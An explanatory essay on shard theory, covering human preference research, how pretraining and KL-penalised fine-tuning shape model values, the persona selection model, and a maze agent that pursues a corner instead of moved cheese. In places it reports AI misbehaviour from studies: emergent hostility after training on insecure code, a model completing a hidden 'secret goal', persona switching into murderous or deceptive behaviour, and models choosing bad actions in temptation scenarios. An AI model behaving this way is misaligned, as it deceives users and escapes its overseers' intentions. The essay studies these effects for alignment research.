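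A defender of fixed values can still say that the workers' values stayed the same and their predictions were wrong. Economists call this error projection bias, in which people who are hungry now overestimate how hungry they will be later.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The strongest results of this kind come from research on what psychologists call constructed preferences. The idea is that people often have no ready-made ranking of their options and work one out when someone asks, so the answer depends on the form of the question. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic provided the classic demonstration in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), using pairs of bets like these:

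- Bet A: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- Bet B: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Lichtenstein and Slovic showed people pairs of bets, each with a safer bet and a riskier one. In one pair, the two bets were worth almost the same on average ($3.95 and $3.94). People first said which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one.

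No single utility function over amounts of money can produce this pattern. The price m that a person puts on a bet should be worth exactly as much to them as the bet, so that U(m) = EU(bet). If B has the higher price and more money is better, then B has the higher expected utility, and the person should have chosen it. The bets and odds were the same both times. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards too little, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning.

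Shard theory could explain where such habits come from. People have learned to think about prices in shops and about risks elsewhere, and each kind of question might activate the habits that were rewarded when they met similar questions before. But the experiment didn't measure anyone's history of rewards, so it doesn't test the claim about reinforcement. It does support the claim that preferences depend on context, which psychologists had made half a century before Pope and Turner.

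### What the theory forbids

Pope and Turner offered the example of tall sunflowers, which nobody has learned to fear, as evidence that their theory can't explain just anything. On AXRP, however, Pope called it "a retrodiction instead of a prediction". He also counts it as a success for the theory that the values of current language models vary with context.

Snakes are a harder test than sunflowers. Many people fear snakes although no snake has ever hurt them, which the reasoning about sunflowers seems to rule out. A shard theorist could say that genes direct infants' attention towards snake-like shapes, so they more easily learn the fear from a parent's reaction or a frightening story. Some psychologists now favour a bias in attention over an inborn fear. But once the theory allows biased attention, second-hand learning and generalisation from similar objects, it could also explain a fear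 of sunflowers if someone discovered one. It rules out only a value that appears without any direct or indirect reinforcement from which it could have grown.

Testing this on adults is hard because nobody has a full record of another person's rewards, but the theory's assumptions are easier to test. Shards would explain little about human values if the brain did not do reinforcement learning, or if evolution had produced a separate mental module for each important motive.

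Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, later reviewed the central essay and thought most of its claims were true or approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. According to Kulveit, earlier work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as a prediction machine, and on minds made of many agents had already described most of them, and the new vocabulary made that work harder to find. Kulveit thought the claims that did seem new, such as the one about the genome, were confused. The experiments on preferences and Kahneman's explanation of the birds both support the complaint about originality. However, an idea's originality doesn't affect whether it is correct or whether it helps predict what a model learns from human data.

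### The objection from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in October 2022 that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. His evidence is that people's values are heritable. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that is due to genetic differences between its members. The simplest way to estimate it is to compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average only half of the genes that vary between people:

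h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

Each r is the correlation between twins of that kind. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 on a scale of political conservatism and fraternal twins at 0.3, heritability is 0.4 and the effect of growing up in the same family is 0.1. The remaining 0.5 comes from measurement error and experiences the twins did not share.

Miller cites a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins. The average heritability was 0.49, and the family environment typically made a negligible difference. He puts the heritability of political values at about 40%, and lists studies that find some genetic influence on religiosity, moral intuitions and tastes in food. He also notes that heritability often rises with age, and that for intelligence it rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. Miller would expect genetic influence to fade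 with age if genes supplied only a few crude reward circuits at birth and everything else came from experience.

Pope and Turner replied that their claim is about how genes act, and that they had never meant to deny genetic influence. Pope's starting guess for any trait is that genes and environment matter about equally. Turner gave the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable although our ancestors were under little evolutionary pressure to do algebra. Genes presumably don't specify circuits for algebra, but they may affect how well certain regions of the brain learn. Steven Byrnes, whose picture of the brain shard theory largely adopts, explained the effect of age in a similar way. A girl whose reward circuits would make authoritarian ideas appealing may not come across any while she is young. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, and eventually finds ideas that suit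 her.

These replies show that heritability doesn't refute the theory. A twin study measures how people differ, not how a brain produces a value. Playing basketball is probably heritable too, mostly because height is. But the theory is compatible with almost any level of heritability, so heritability data don't support it either.

The small effect of the family is more awkward for shard theory. Parents praise and punish much the same things in all their children, so if reinforcement builds values, this should make siblings' values more alike. Most twin studies compare families within one culture, so they can't show what would happen to children who grew up under very different rewards. Even so, they don't support the seventh of Chan's theses, that we can reliably shape an agent's final values through its schedule of rewards. However, AI companies have far more control over a model's experience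 than parents have over a child's.

Miller's objection applies only to the argument that brains and models acquire values in similar ways. A heritable value can depend on context as much as a learned one, and a model trained on human writing would encounter the same behaviour in either case.

### Goals that reach across contexts

*Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* raises a different problem, which also affects the data. It argues that people get most of the concepts behind their long-term plans by listening to and watching others, and comparatively few from their own rewards. Rewards do draw people's attention to particular things. In one experiment it describes, people learned to find coloured circles, some of which earned them money, and those colours went on catching their eye. But people also direct their attention according to their goals. Someone who reaches for a carton of juice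 may stop because they are on a diet, or because the juice belongs to a colleague. The diet applies even in kitchens and restaurants they have never visited.

A shard theorist can describe the diet as a shard that many situations activate, since contexts include a person's own thoughts. This is consistent with the theory, but it greatly weakens the prediction that influences stay tied to contexts like those in which they formed, because a rule that someone can recall anywhere can operate anywhere. However, the essay also notes that dieting would be easy if conscious plans always won. One commenter on the essay thought shard theory was right about very basic reinforcement learners and wondered whether larger ones, working over longer periods, would develop higher-level goals.

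### Traits and situations

Psychologists have argued for almost a century about how consistent people are from one situation to another. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classrooms, at games and at home. A child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between two tests was 0.23. Walter Mischel reviewed this and later research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that measures of a trait rarely correlated above about 0.3 with behaviour in a particular situation. Many readers concluded that character traits hardly exist.

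Defenders of traits, most prominently Seymour Epstein in 1979, replied that a single act is a poor measure of anything, and that averages over many acts are far more stable. A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If single tests correlate at r, then the averages of two sets of k similar tests should correlate at

r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If single tests correlate at r = 0.23, total scores on two sets of nine tests should correlate at 0.73. So it can be fairly easy to predict which children will cheat most over a year, even when it is nearly impossible to predict whether a child will cheat on a particular spelling test. William Fleeson (2001) found both patterns in adults who reported on their own behaviour several times a day for two to three weeks. A typical person acted in both introverted and extraverted ways, but people's averages were almost perfectly stable.

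Mischel's later work suggests that the variation around the average is partly systematic. Over six weeks, he, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright recorded how each child at a summer camp behaved in five kinds of situation, such as being teased by another child or warned by an adult. Two children with similar overall levels of aggression could be aggressive in quite different situations. One might lash out when an adult gave a warning, and the other when another child made a friendly approach. These patterns tended to recur, and Mischel and Shoda called them "if–then" profiles.

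This is close to what shard theory predicts about people, though it doesn't show that past rewards produced the profiles. It also means human data contain both kinds of structure. A learner that sees a great deal of one person's behaviour can work out a stable average, but to predict what the person will do next, it also needs to know which situations trigger which behaviour.

The case for context-bound values in models would be weaker if people's if–then profiles added little to what their general dispositions predict. Researchers could test this by observing the same people many times at work, at home and among strangers. If people's honesty at work predicted their honesty at home almost as well as it predicted their honesty at work a month later, most of what a model could learn about honesty from them would be a general disposition. The analogy between brains and models would also be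 weaker if identical twins raised apart, under very different rewards, had the same if–then profiles, while unrelated children with similar histories of reward did not. Reinforcement would then explain little about which situations trigger which values in people, and there would be less reason to expect it to explain this in machines.

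## How learning to imitate people passes on their values

Shard theory began as a theory of reinforcement learning. Udell's overview, *Shard Theory*, describes it as a theory of how an agent's schedule of reinforcement relates to the values it learns. A language model, however, gets most of its training from predicting text, without any reward. If values came only from reward, a model would have none until fine-tuning began.

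Pope and Turner said much less about this case. In their central essay, prediction builds the world model and reward builds the values. Pope went further on AXRP, where he argued that people hold some of their values in the plans they expect, and that language models already have values that vary with the prompt. He explained neither claim in as much detail as the story of the baby and the juice. The missing steps are fairly easy to fill in from how prediction works, but the result extends shard theory and could be wrong even if Pope and Turner are right about how the baby comes to value juice.

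### What a model learns by predicting text

In pretraining, a model receives part of a document and gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training process then looks up the token that the author actually wrote, w, and computes a loss:

L = −log π(w | c)

Here c is everything that came before w. The loss is small if the model gave the author's choice a high probability. Averaged over many documents, it is smallest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each continuation after c. A perfectly trained model would therefore represent the whole range of things people write in a given situation, rather than imitate any one author.

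Suppose beginners' questions on a knitting forum get a helpful reply 60% of the time, and questions in a political comment thread get one 10% of the time. For simplicity, treat each reply as one token, either helpful or unhelpful, and suppose the two settings are equally common. A model that had learned only how helpful people are on average would give a helpful reply a probability of 0.35 in both settings, and its average loss (with natural logarithms) would be 0.65. A model that distinguished the settings would have an average loss of 0.50. Training therefore teaches the model when people are helpful as well as how often.

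The update that does this is

θ ← θ + α × ∇log π(w | c)

which is the REINFORCE rule with the reward fixed at 1 and a human author choosing the action. Whatever was present in the text when the author wrote something helpful gains influence over helpfulness, just as the juice and the kitchen both gained influence over the baby's grabbing. An imitator is better than the baby at losing accidental cues, though. If helpful replies often follow posts that open with "Hi all", the greeting will gain some influence. Rude replies to other posts with the same greeting will then reduce it, because every document changes the weights, whereas the baby learned nothing from a grab that earned no reward.

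An imitator also doesn't have to stumble on a behaviour before training can strengthen it. It inherits the results of other people's rewards without having their experiences, so a model can write nervously about snakes although nothing has ever frightened it. For such a model, the theory's rule that values need a history of reinforcement becomes much looser: somebody must have written as if they had the value, or something close to it. (Whether the resulting influence counts as a shard depends on whether an update from prediction counts as reinforcement. Since the formula is the same, little seems to hang on this.)

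What people write also differs from what they do. They feel more obliged to save a drowning child nearby than one far away, but they have also written many essays arguing that distance makes no moral difference. A model that predicts both essays and fiction well will be impartial when it writes an essay and partial when it writes a short story. It might learn a more general principle than most people act on, because principles are easier to write down than to follow. So even if shard theory is right, we shouldn't expect a model's values to be exactly as narrow as human conduct.

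The forum example is ambiguous in another way. The same people might be kinder when they talk about knitting, or kinder people might take up knitting. Either way, the frequencies are 60% and 10%, and a model that learns them has the same loss. The model could represent the difference as a fact about settings or about the sort of person who writes in them. Pretraining alone doesn't determine which representation it learns, but the two can lead to very different behaviour after fine-tuning.

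### Proposing plans and ranking them

Pope distinguishes generative values, which affect which plans and predictions occur to people, from discriminative values, which affect how people rank them. To illustrate generative values, he asks how beetles will adapt if experimenters keep selecting the groups with the smallest populations. Many people imagine the beetles nobly holding back from breeding, but in real experiments of this kind, beetles became more inclined to eat each other's eggs and young. Those who guess wrongly usually failed to think of cannibalism, rather than considering and rejecting it, because their values affected which factual predictions occurred to them.

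Next-token prediction copies generative values most directly. If someone asks a pretrained model how a café could attract more customers, it will probably suggest discounts or longer opening hours. It will rarely suggest burning down a competing café, because people rarely write that. The model can also learn discriminative values from the reviews, verdicts and advice columns people write, and developers add more by training it on ratings.

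Learned rankings can be fragile, however. Pope described a classifier that researchers had trained on only about 200 examples to score text for positive sentiment. By attaching it to a language model, they could make the model write more cheerfully. But Pope thought that searching all possible text for the highest score would probably produce nonsense. The classifier was useful because the language model supplied it with sensible sentences. If that is typical, much of a system's good behaviour depends on which plans imitation makes it likely to propose, and a system that searched much more widely for highly ranked plans would lose that protection. Pope did not claim to know whether one shard can both propose and rank, or whether different shards do each job.

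On AXRP, Pope also said that language models arguably have broader values than humans do, because with the right prompt they can act on almost anyone's values. He pictures both people and models as moving between goals rather than having a fixed one, with rules for which goal comes next when something changes in their surroundings or thoughts. He said his own goal during the interview was to explain himself well and not look stupid, rather than to choose each word for its effect on the long-term future. Similarly, a model might try to win while continuing a chess game and try to placate a customer while drafting an apology.

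On Pope and Turner's broad definition of a value, a model that is continuing *Othello* has Iago's values while it writes his lines, and this does no harm. This is an odd sense of having values, since an actor who plays Iago well doesn't want to ruin anyone. But the distinction between playing a character and having its values matters less once a model can send emails and run code, because the system then carries out whatever the character decides to do.

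### Fine-tuning as reweighting

A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. If developers fine-tuned it solely to maximise expected reward, it would end up giving only the highest-scoring answer to each request. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

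To prevent it, developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. They then maximise

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

where r(x) is the reward for an answer x and π₀ is the base model. KL(π, π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log π(x) − log π₀(x) over the fine-tuned model's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β determines how much reward the model must gain to justify a given departure.

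There is an exact solution. Define a new distribution by

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective and collecting terms gives

J(π) = β × log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a divergence cannot be negative, so J is highest when π equals π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for an agent's whole sequence of states. Fine-tuning of this kind therefore aims to multiply each answer's base probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and then rescale. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

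Pope similarly described fine-tuning as sampling from the pretrained model on the condition that the reward is high. He also described a method that makes the condition explicit. Researchers label pretraining passages as showing good or bad behaviour, and later put the "good" label in front of a request. The model has learned to imitate both kinds of behaviour, and the label prompts it to imitate the good kind.

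Suppose that raters give a helpful reply 1 point more than an unhelpful one, both on the knitting forum and in the political thread, and that β is 0.5. The odds of a helpful reply rise by a factor of exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. On the knitting forum they go from 1.5 to 11.1, which raises the probability from 0.60 to 0.92. In the political thread they go from 0.11 to 0.82, and the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.45. The raters wanted help equally in both places, but the model is still twice as likely to give it in one as in the other. A smaller β allows the reward to change the model more:

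| β | Helpful on the knitting forum | Helpful in the political thread |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The odds on the knitting forum are 13.5 times those in the political thread in every row, but in the last row the difference in behaviour would be too small to notice. How much of the human pattern survives in practice therefore depends on how hard developers train and whether they reward the same behaviour in every context.

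Real fine-tuning only approximates this. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities, including how steadily reward rises as a model moves away from its base. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The account also conflicts with experiments by Liu and colleagues, who found that the order of training mattered a good deal. If each round of training penalises departures from the model it starts with, two rounds amount to two multiplications, and their order shouldn't matter.

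A more important limitation is that the objective covers only the requests that appear in fine-tuning. If raters see only knitting questions, the formula doesn't determine how the model handles politics, which depends on how the network generalises. Pope gave an example of how much can depend on the choice of data. Pretrained models often represent whether one sentence logically implies another. When researchers fine-tune them to detect this, some rely instead on how many words the sentences share. Both concepts were in the model before fine-tuning, and the fine-tuning examples determine which one it uses. Similarly, rewarding help on the knitting forum could strengthen "be helpful about knitting", "be a kind person" or, since models already have a concept of reward, as Turner conceded in 2025, something about pleasing the raters.

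### The persona account

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argue that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that fine-tuning selects and refines the one who speaks as the assistant. They expect fine-tuning to mainly affect what kind of person the model simulates. They don't claim the idea as their own, since several people had proposed it by 2022.

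On this account, each training example is evidence about the assistant's character. If h is a hypothesis about the character, x a request and y the answer that training encourages, then

P(h | x, y) ∝ P(h) × P(y | x, h)

Suppose a base model considers two characters equally likely. The kind one gives helpful replies 90% of the time, whatever the subject, and the callous one 30% of the time, so the model replies helpfully with probability 0.60. If developers train it on one helpful answer about cooking, the probability of the kind character rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the probability of a helpful answer about tax law rises from 0.60 to 0.75. After three such cooking answers, the probability of a helpful tax answer is 0.88. In the persona account, the amount of spread from cooking to tax depends on what the cooking answers implied about whoever gave them. Shard theory would also allow some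 spread, but the amount should depend on what the two situations have in common, such as a polite question from a stranger.

Shard theory and the persona selection model both predict that behaviour varies with context. In its formal statement, *The Persona Selection Model* explicitly rejects the idea that the assistant is a single character who stays the same in every context. Fine-tuning leaves a distribution over characters, and the prompt narrows it further. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it behaved like the murderous Terminator of the first film, which is set in that year. The accounts differ on whether context switches a whole bundle of traits at once or each trait has its own triggers.

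Some results suggest that models learn traits in bundles. Researchers who trained a model to use archaic names for birds found that it could answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Old bird names and the number of states have few cues in common, but the same writers would have used both. Training a model to write insecure code can also make it hostile in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues report that models use the same internal representations for the assistant as for characters in their training data, and that researchers can make an assistant sycophantic or sarcastic by activating features that respond to such people in ordinary text.

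Imitation can also give a model goals that no reward encouraged. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model filled in "making paperclips". This would be very hard to explain by its fine-tuning. The model presumably drew on the many people who have written about AI thought experiments in which a runaway machine has that goal.

Other observations fit a single character less well. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as a fragment of a computer file and continued the file. Its helpfulness seems to depend on the chat format, much as a shard theorist would expect. Yet some preferences have effects beyond that format. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a text in which a user was about to toss a coin. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a script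 for poisoning a city's water. When the model continued the user's words, it wrote "heads" with probability 88% and "tails" with probability 1%. Across 50 versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. A preference that developers had trained into the assistant's replies was evidently influencing the model's prediction of the toss, similar to how a value influences a prediction in the case of Pope's beetles.

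Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. They consider a model that has learned to play two characters, Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest. The switch would be a contextual influence on behaviour that belongs to no persona, which is roughly what shard theory would lead us to look for. Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning would give such mechanisms more opportunity to develop, though they had not noticed their account becoming less useful as this training increased during 2025.

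### Training on text about AI

If a model builds the assistant partly out of what it has read about AIs, then changing that reading should change the assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI. Two more got the ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, such as news reports and stories, in which AIs faced a temptation and either gave in or behaved well. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. They had written synthetic documents to match some of the scenarios, and held others out:

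| Pretraining text | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The differences partly persisted after fine-tuning. The models were fine-tuned identically on example answers and preferences, then prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless. On the matching scenarios, the model first trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model first trained on ordinary text.

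This is good evidence that prediction alone can give a model behavioural tendencies, since no one had rewarded these models when the researchers first tested them. It is weaker evidence that the models learned characters rather than context-bound habits. The held-out scenarios were also about AIs facing temptation, so a habit tied to that situation would have carried over just as well. The documents about badly behaved AIs had no effect on the model's choices in the held-out scenarios, which is surprising if they taught the model that the assistant is a bad character. After fine-tuning, the model trained on them made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. The tests were also multiple-choice, and a model that picks the right answer might still behave differently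 in the middle of a long task.

A sharper experiment would test whether the effects of training spread within a setting or across the traits of a kind of person. Researchers could train a model to be patient with beginners on a programming forum, then test whether it admits mistakes to experts there more readily and whether it is more patient when comforting a tired parent in a letter. If patience in the letter rose much more than honesty on the forum, a persona-based account could explain the result more easily. The results would favor shard theory if the changes depended on the setting, or if traits that usually occur in the same people changed independently when training had never activated them together. If base models were just as generous in settings where the people they learned from were not, that would be evidence against the broader idea that imitation copies the conditions under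 which people act on a value.

### Would a human-like process produce kindness?

Pope hopes that an AI that forms values as people do will end up with values people can live with. He compares the problem to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it loses the texture of the brushstrokes and the smell of the paint. If you don't know which features matter, it is safer to repeat the process that made the original. Since nobody can list everything that matters about human values, Pope would rather recreate the process that forms them than specify the result. Filan replies that a camera gives much finer control over anything one can measure. Pope answers that nobody has a working alternative to deep learning, so there is no equivalent of the camera to use.

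Pope thinks the process is robust, partly because blind people have much the same moral values as sighted people. He also argues that an AI doesn't need an exact copy of anyone's values. It mainly needs to want to keep being good, which he thinks is far simpler to learn than what goodness requires in every situation.

The comparison with painting fits language models less well than Pope suggests. A person's values develop from rewards, hunger, friendships and injuries, but a language model learns mostly from what people wrote down afterwards, so pretraining is closer to taking the photograph. It reproduces human values in great detail where they show up in text, but may miss whatever people never put into words. Pope's argument from unknown features therefore also counts against imitation.

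Pope also concedes that shard theory cannot rule out evil, "because then it would be a wrong framework of humans". Some people are cruel, and the same kind of learning process produced them. He thinks the theory shows only that prediction plus reinforcement can produce good values. Under the reweighting formula, if 1% of a base model's replies would be cruel, and cruelty lowers a reply's reward by 1 point with β at 0.5, fine-tuning reduces the figure to about 0.14%. The rate will be much higher in some contexts than in others, for the same reason that the political thread stayed less helpful.

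Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, was far more pessimistic. In his 2022 essay *Niceness is unnatural*, he names shard theory's advocates among those he is responding to. He argues that our ancestors were kind because kindness helped them form alliances and so have more children. But other traits could have helped them form alliances too, such as a reputation for honesty or a mind that others could easily read. Human kindness also has many arbitrary details, such as how long patience lasts, which kinds of cheating people resent, and how far they adopt each other's goals. In a very different mind, those details could differ so much that we wouldn't recognise the result as kindness.

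This argument is strong for an agent that learns to cooperate from reward alone, but much weaker for an imitator, because human writing contains the details. A model that predicts how long people stay patient with a rude customer has learned something about the limits of human patience, so it doesn't have to develop its own limits from scratch.

Soares also suspects that empathy depends on a quirk of the brain. People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, so that imagining someone else's pain is painful. An AI with a different design might represent human pain accurately and not care. The finding that models use the same representations for the assistant as for human characters is a partial answer, because Soares thought an AI would probably lack this kind of overlap. It doesn't show that representing a user's distress motivates a model to relieve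 it. Researchers could test this by suppressing the shared representations of distress and checking whether the model becomes less helpful to distressed users in particular but still recognises their distress equally well.

Soares's last argument is stronger if imitation copies the conditions under which a value operates. He imagines an AI that is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. When it reflects on this, it might decide to care about people it cannot see, or it might decide that the kindness was a mistake and discard it. Human values have the same gaps, as the drowning child illustrates, so a faithful imitator would start with them. It would also have read a lot about how people deal with such inconsistencies. Some people conclude that they should do more for distant strangers, and others that they owe strangers nothing, so even a perfect imitation of human reflection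 would not guarantee the kinder answer.

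## How competing influences settle a choice in a maze-solving network

A learner's influences can conflict, as when someone who likes doughnuts but wants to lose weight comes to a bakery. Shard theorists describe such conflicts as settled by bidding. Each active shard makes a plan more or less likely, depending on what the world model predicts the plan would lead to. The juice shard, for example, bids for plans that end with juice. A planner, meaning whatever machinery assembles and compares plans, then turns all the bids into a single course of action. It might start with an empty plan, try changes, keep any that the active shards favour on balance, and stop when no change helps.

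### Adding up bids

The simplest version is a weighted sum. The total support for a plan p in context c is

S(p) = Σ aᵢ(c) × vᵢ(p)

where aᵢ(c) is how active shard i is in that context, vᵢ(p) is how much it favours the plan (a negative number if it opposes it), and the sum runs over the shards. The learner could pick the plan with the most support, or turn the totals into probabilities with the softmax function from the juice example. A utility maximiser could use a similar sum, but its weights would be the same in every context.

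*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling*, a forum post that tries to make bidding precise, imagines a person with one shard for doughnuts and another for being thin. How active each one is depends on the surroundings:

| What is there | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| A doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| A doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| A mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
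| Nothing remarkable | 1 | 1 |

Suppose going for a doughnut scores +1 on the doughnut shard and −1 on the thinness shard, and staying put scores 0 on both. With a doughnut in the room, the doughnut shard has a weight of 10 and the thinness shard a weight of 1, so the total for going is 10 − 1 = 9 and the person eats the doughnut. In front of a mirror, the weights are reversed, so the total is 1 − 10 = −9 and the person doesn't go looking for one.

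When a room has several of these features, the choice depends on how their activations combine. Suppose the person is in front of a mirror, with a doughnut in each of two neighbouring rooms. If activations add, the doughnut shard totals 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 and the thinness shard totals 12, so the person narrowly resists. If they multiply, the totals are 25 and 10, and the person goes for a doughnut. If the second doughnut has no further effect, the person resists under both rules. The post raises all these possibilities and leaves it to experiments to decide between them.

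The lamprey, a jawless fish, settles choices another way. Separate brain regions specialise in behaviours such as fleeing or tracking prey, and a structure called the striatum lets only the strongest signal through to the muscles. Under that rule, two weak influences could never together override a strong one, although they can when influences are added.

Shard theory doesn't specify which rule a learner uses, or even that bids are numbers. The post says this makes any particular shard explanation hard to prove wrong. It suggests that a shard model of a maze-solving agent would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's moves, or if the only function that worked was a list of every situation and the agent's move in it. One reader asked whether shards had to be reasonably far-sighted, since otherwise someone could explain any action by saying that a shard had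 bid for it. The author basically agreed. Requiring far-sightedness would rule out inventing a "twitch shard" to explain a twitch, but it would also exclude the small, reflex-like shards that Udell describes.

### An agent trained to find cheese

In 2023 Turner's group looked for competing influences inside a real network. They studied a maze agent trained to find cheese by Langosco and colleagues, whose CoinRun agents had run past the coin. Its network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across an image. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, sees the whole maze from above and chooses one step at a time. During training, reaching the cheese earned it a reward of 10 and ended the episode. It was trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million steps, until it found the cheese nearly every time.

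During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5×5 squares of the maze, so heading for the corner was almost the same as heading for the cheese. The juice and the kitchen went together for the baby in much the same way. After training, the group put the cheese elsewhere.

### What readers expected

Before publishing any results, Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer asked readers to commit themselves, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. One question offered three descriptions of the network. It might have a single objective that it plans for, several goals that different contexts activate, or something weirder than either. Four of the replies gave these odds:

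| Reply | Single objective | Several contextual goals | Something weirder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| C | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| D | 0.5% | no figure | 99% |

A fifth reader, who had already talked to the team about some results, thought a single objective would be surprising. This reader mostly expected several goals but also took the third option seriously, because the insides of networks are rarely tidy. So even before seeing any data, most of these readers doubted that the agent had one goal. Evidence against a single goal is therefore weaker support for shard theory in particular, since people with other views expected it too.

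Some questions also asked readers to predict the team's conclusions, which could differ from the truth. Reader C gave 80% odds to a single objective but 85% odds that the team would report at least two sub-policies, one for the cheese and one for the corner. Reader D declined to forecast the team's conclusion and told the team to conclude what it wanted. Another reader suggested that the team also write down what it expected if its assumptions were false, because it is easy to explain away a single failed prediction and keep the assumption behind it.

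### Cheese or corner

After the cheese was moved, the agent went to it in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. In one maze it came within three squares of the cheese and continued to the corner. In a few mazes it went to neither. In their first report, a March 2023 forum post called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the researchers acknowledged that they had expected two goals and had at first dismissed the other cases as exceptions. They came to think that the agent's goals were richer than "get the cheese" and "go to the corner". This brings the result somewhat closer to the third option in the forecasts.

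Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, the paper that followed in October, studied mazes with a decision square, the point where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner divide. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in its old region. That left 5,239. Someone who always guessed that the agent would reach the cheese would have been right in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances was right in 82.4%. The agent was more likely to reach the cheese

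- the closer the cheese was to the top-right corner, in a straight line;
- the fewer steps it was from the decision square to the cheese;
- the closer the cheese was to the decision square, in a straight line through any walls.

The first of these mattered most. The March post shows one maze in which the agent detours four squares for cheese near the corner, and another in which it won't detour two squares for cheese further from the corner. On a shard account, cheese near the corner activates the cheese influence more strongly because the situation resembles those in which the agent was rewarded. In an April 2023 follow-up post, *Behavioural statistics for a maze-solving agent*, Peli Grietzer and Turner found that the influence of distance changed fairly smoothly. Some forecasters had expected a sharp cut-off, with the agent turning towards the cheese only within about five squares.

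Predicting from the three distances is modestly more accurate than always guessing "cheese", with an error rate of 17.6% rather than 28.6%. Some of the remaining errors may be unavoidable, because the agent samples its steps from the policy's probabilities. The predictions come from a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the distances into a probability. For a choice between two options, this has the same form as applying softmax to two totals of bids. The regression is therefore a crude bidding model, but almost any theory in which distance matters would lead a researcher to fit the same model.

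### The distance through the walls

The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters most for the argument against a simple utility function. Suppose an agent assigns fixed values V₁ to the cheese and V₂ to the corner, and discounts both by a factor γ for every step it has to take. At the decision square it goes for the cheese if

γ^m × V₁ > γ^n × V₂

where m and n are the numbers of steps to the cheese and to the corner. With equal values and γ = 0.9, it would choose cheese 3 steps away over a corner 10 steps away, but would choose the corner if the cheese were 12 steps away. So an agent with one unchanging utility function can also go to the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. But it should care only about steps, and a straight line through a wall tells it nothing about how far it has to walk. Turner had proposed looking for an effect of straight-line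 distance before the project began.

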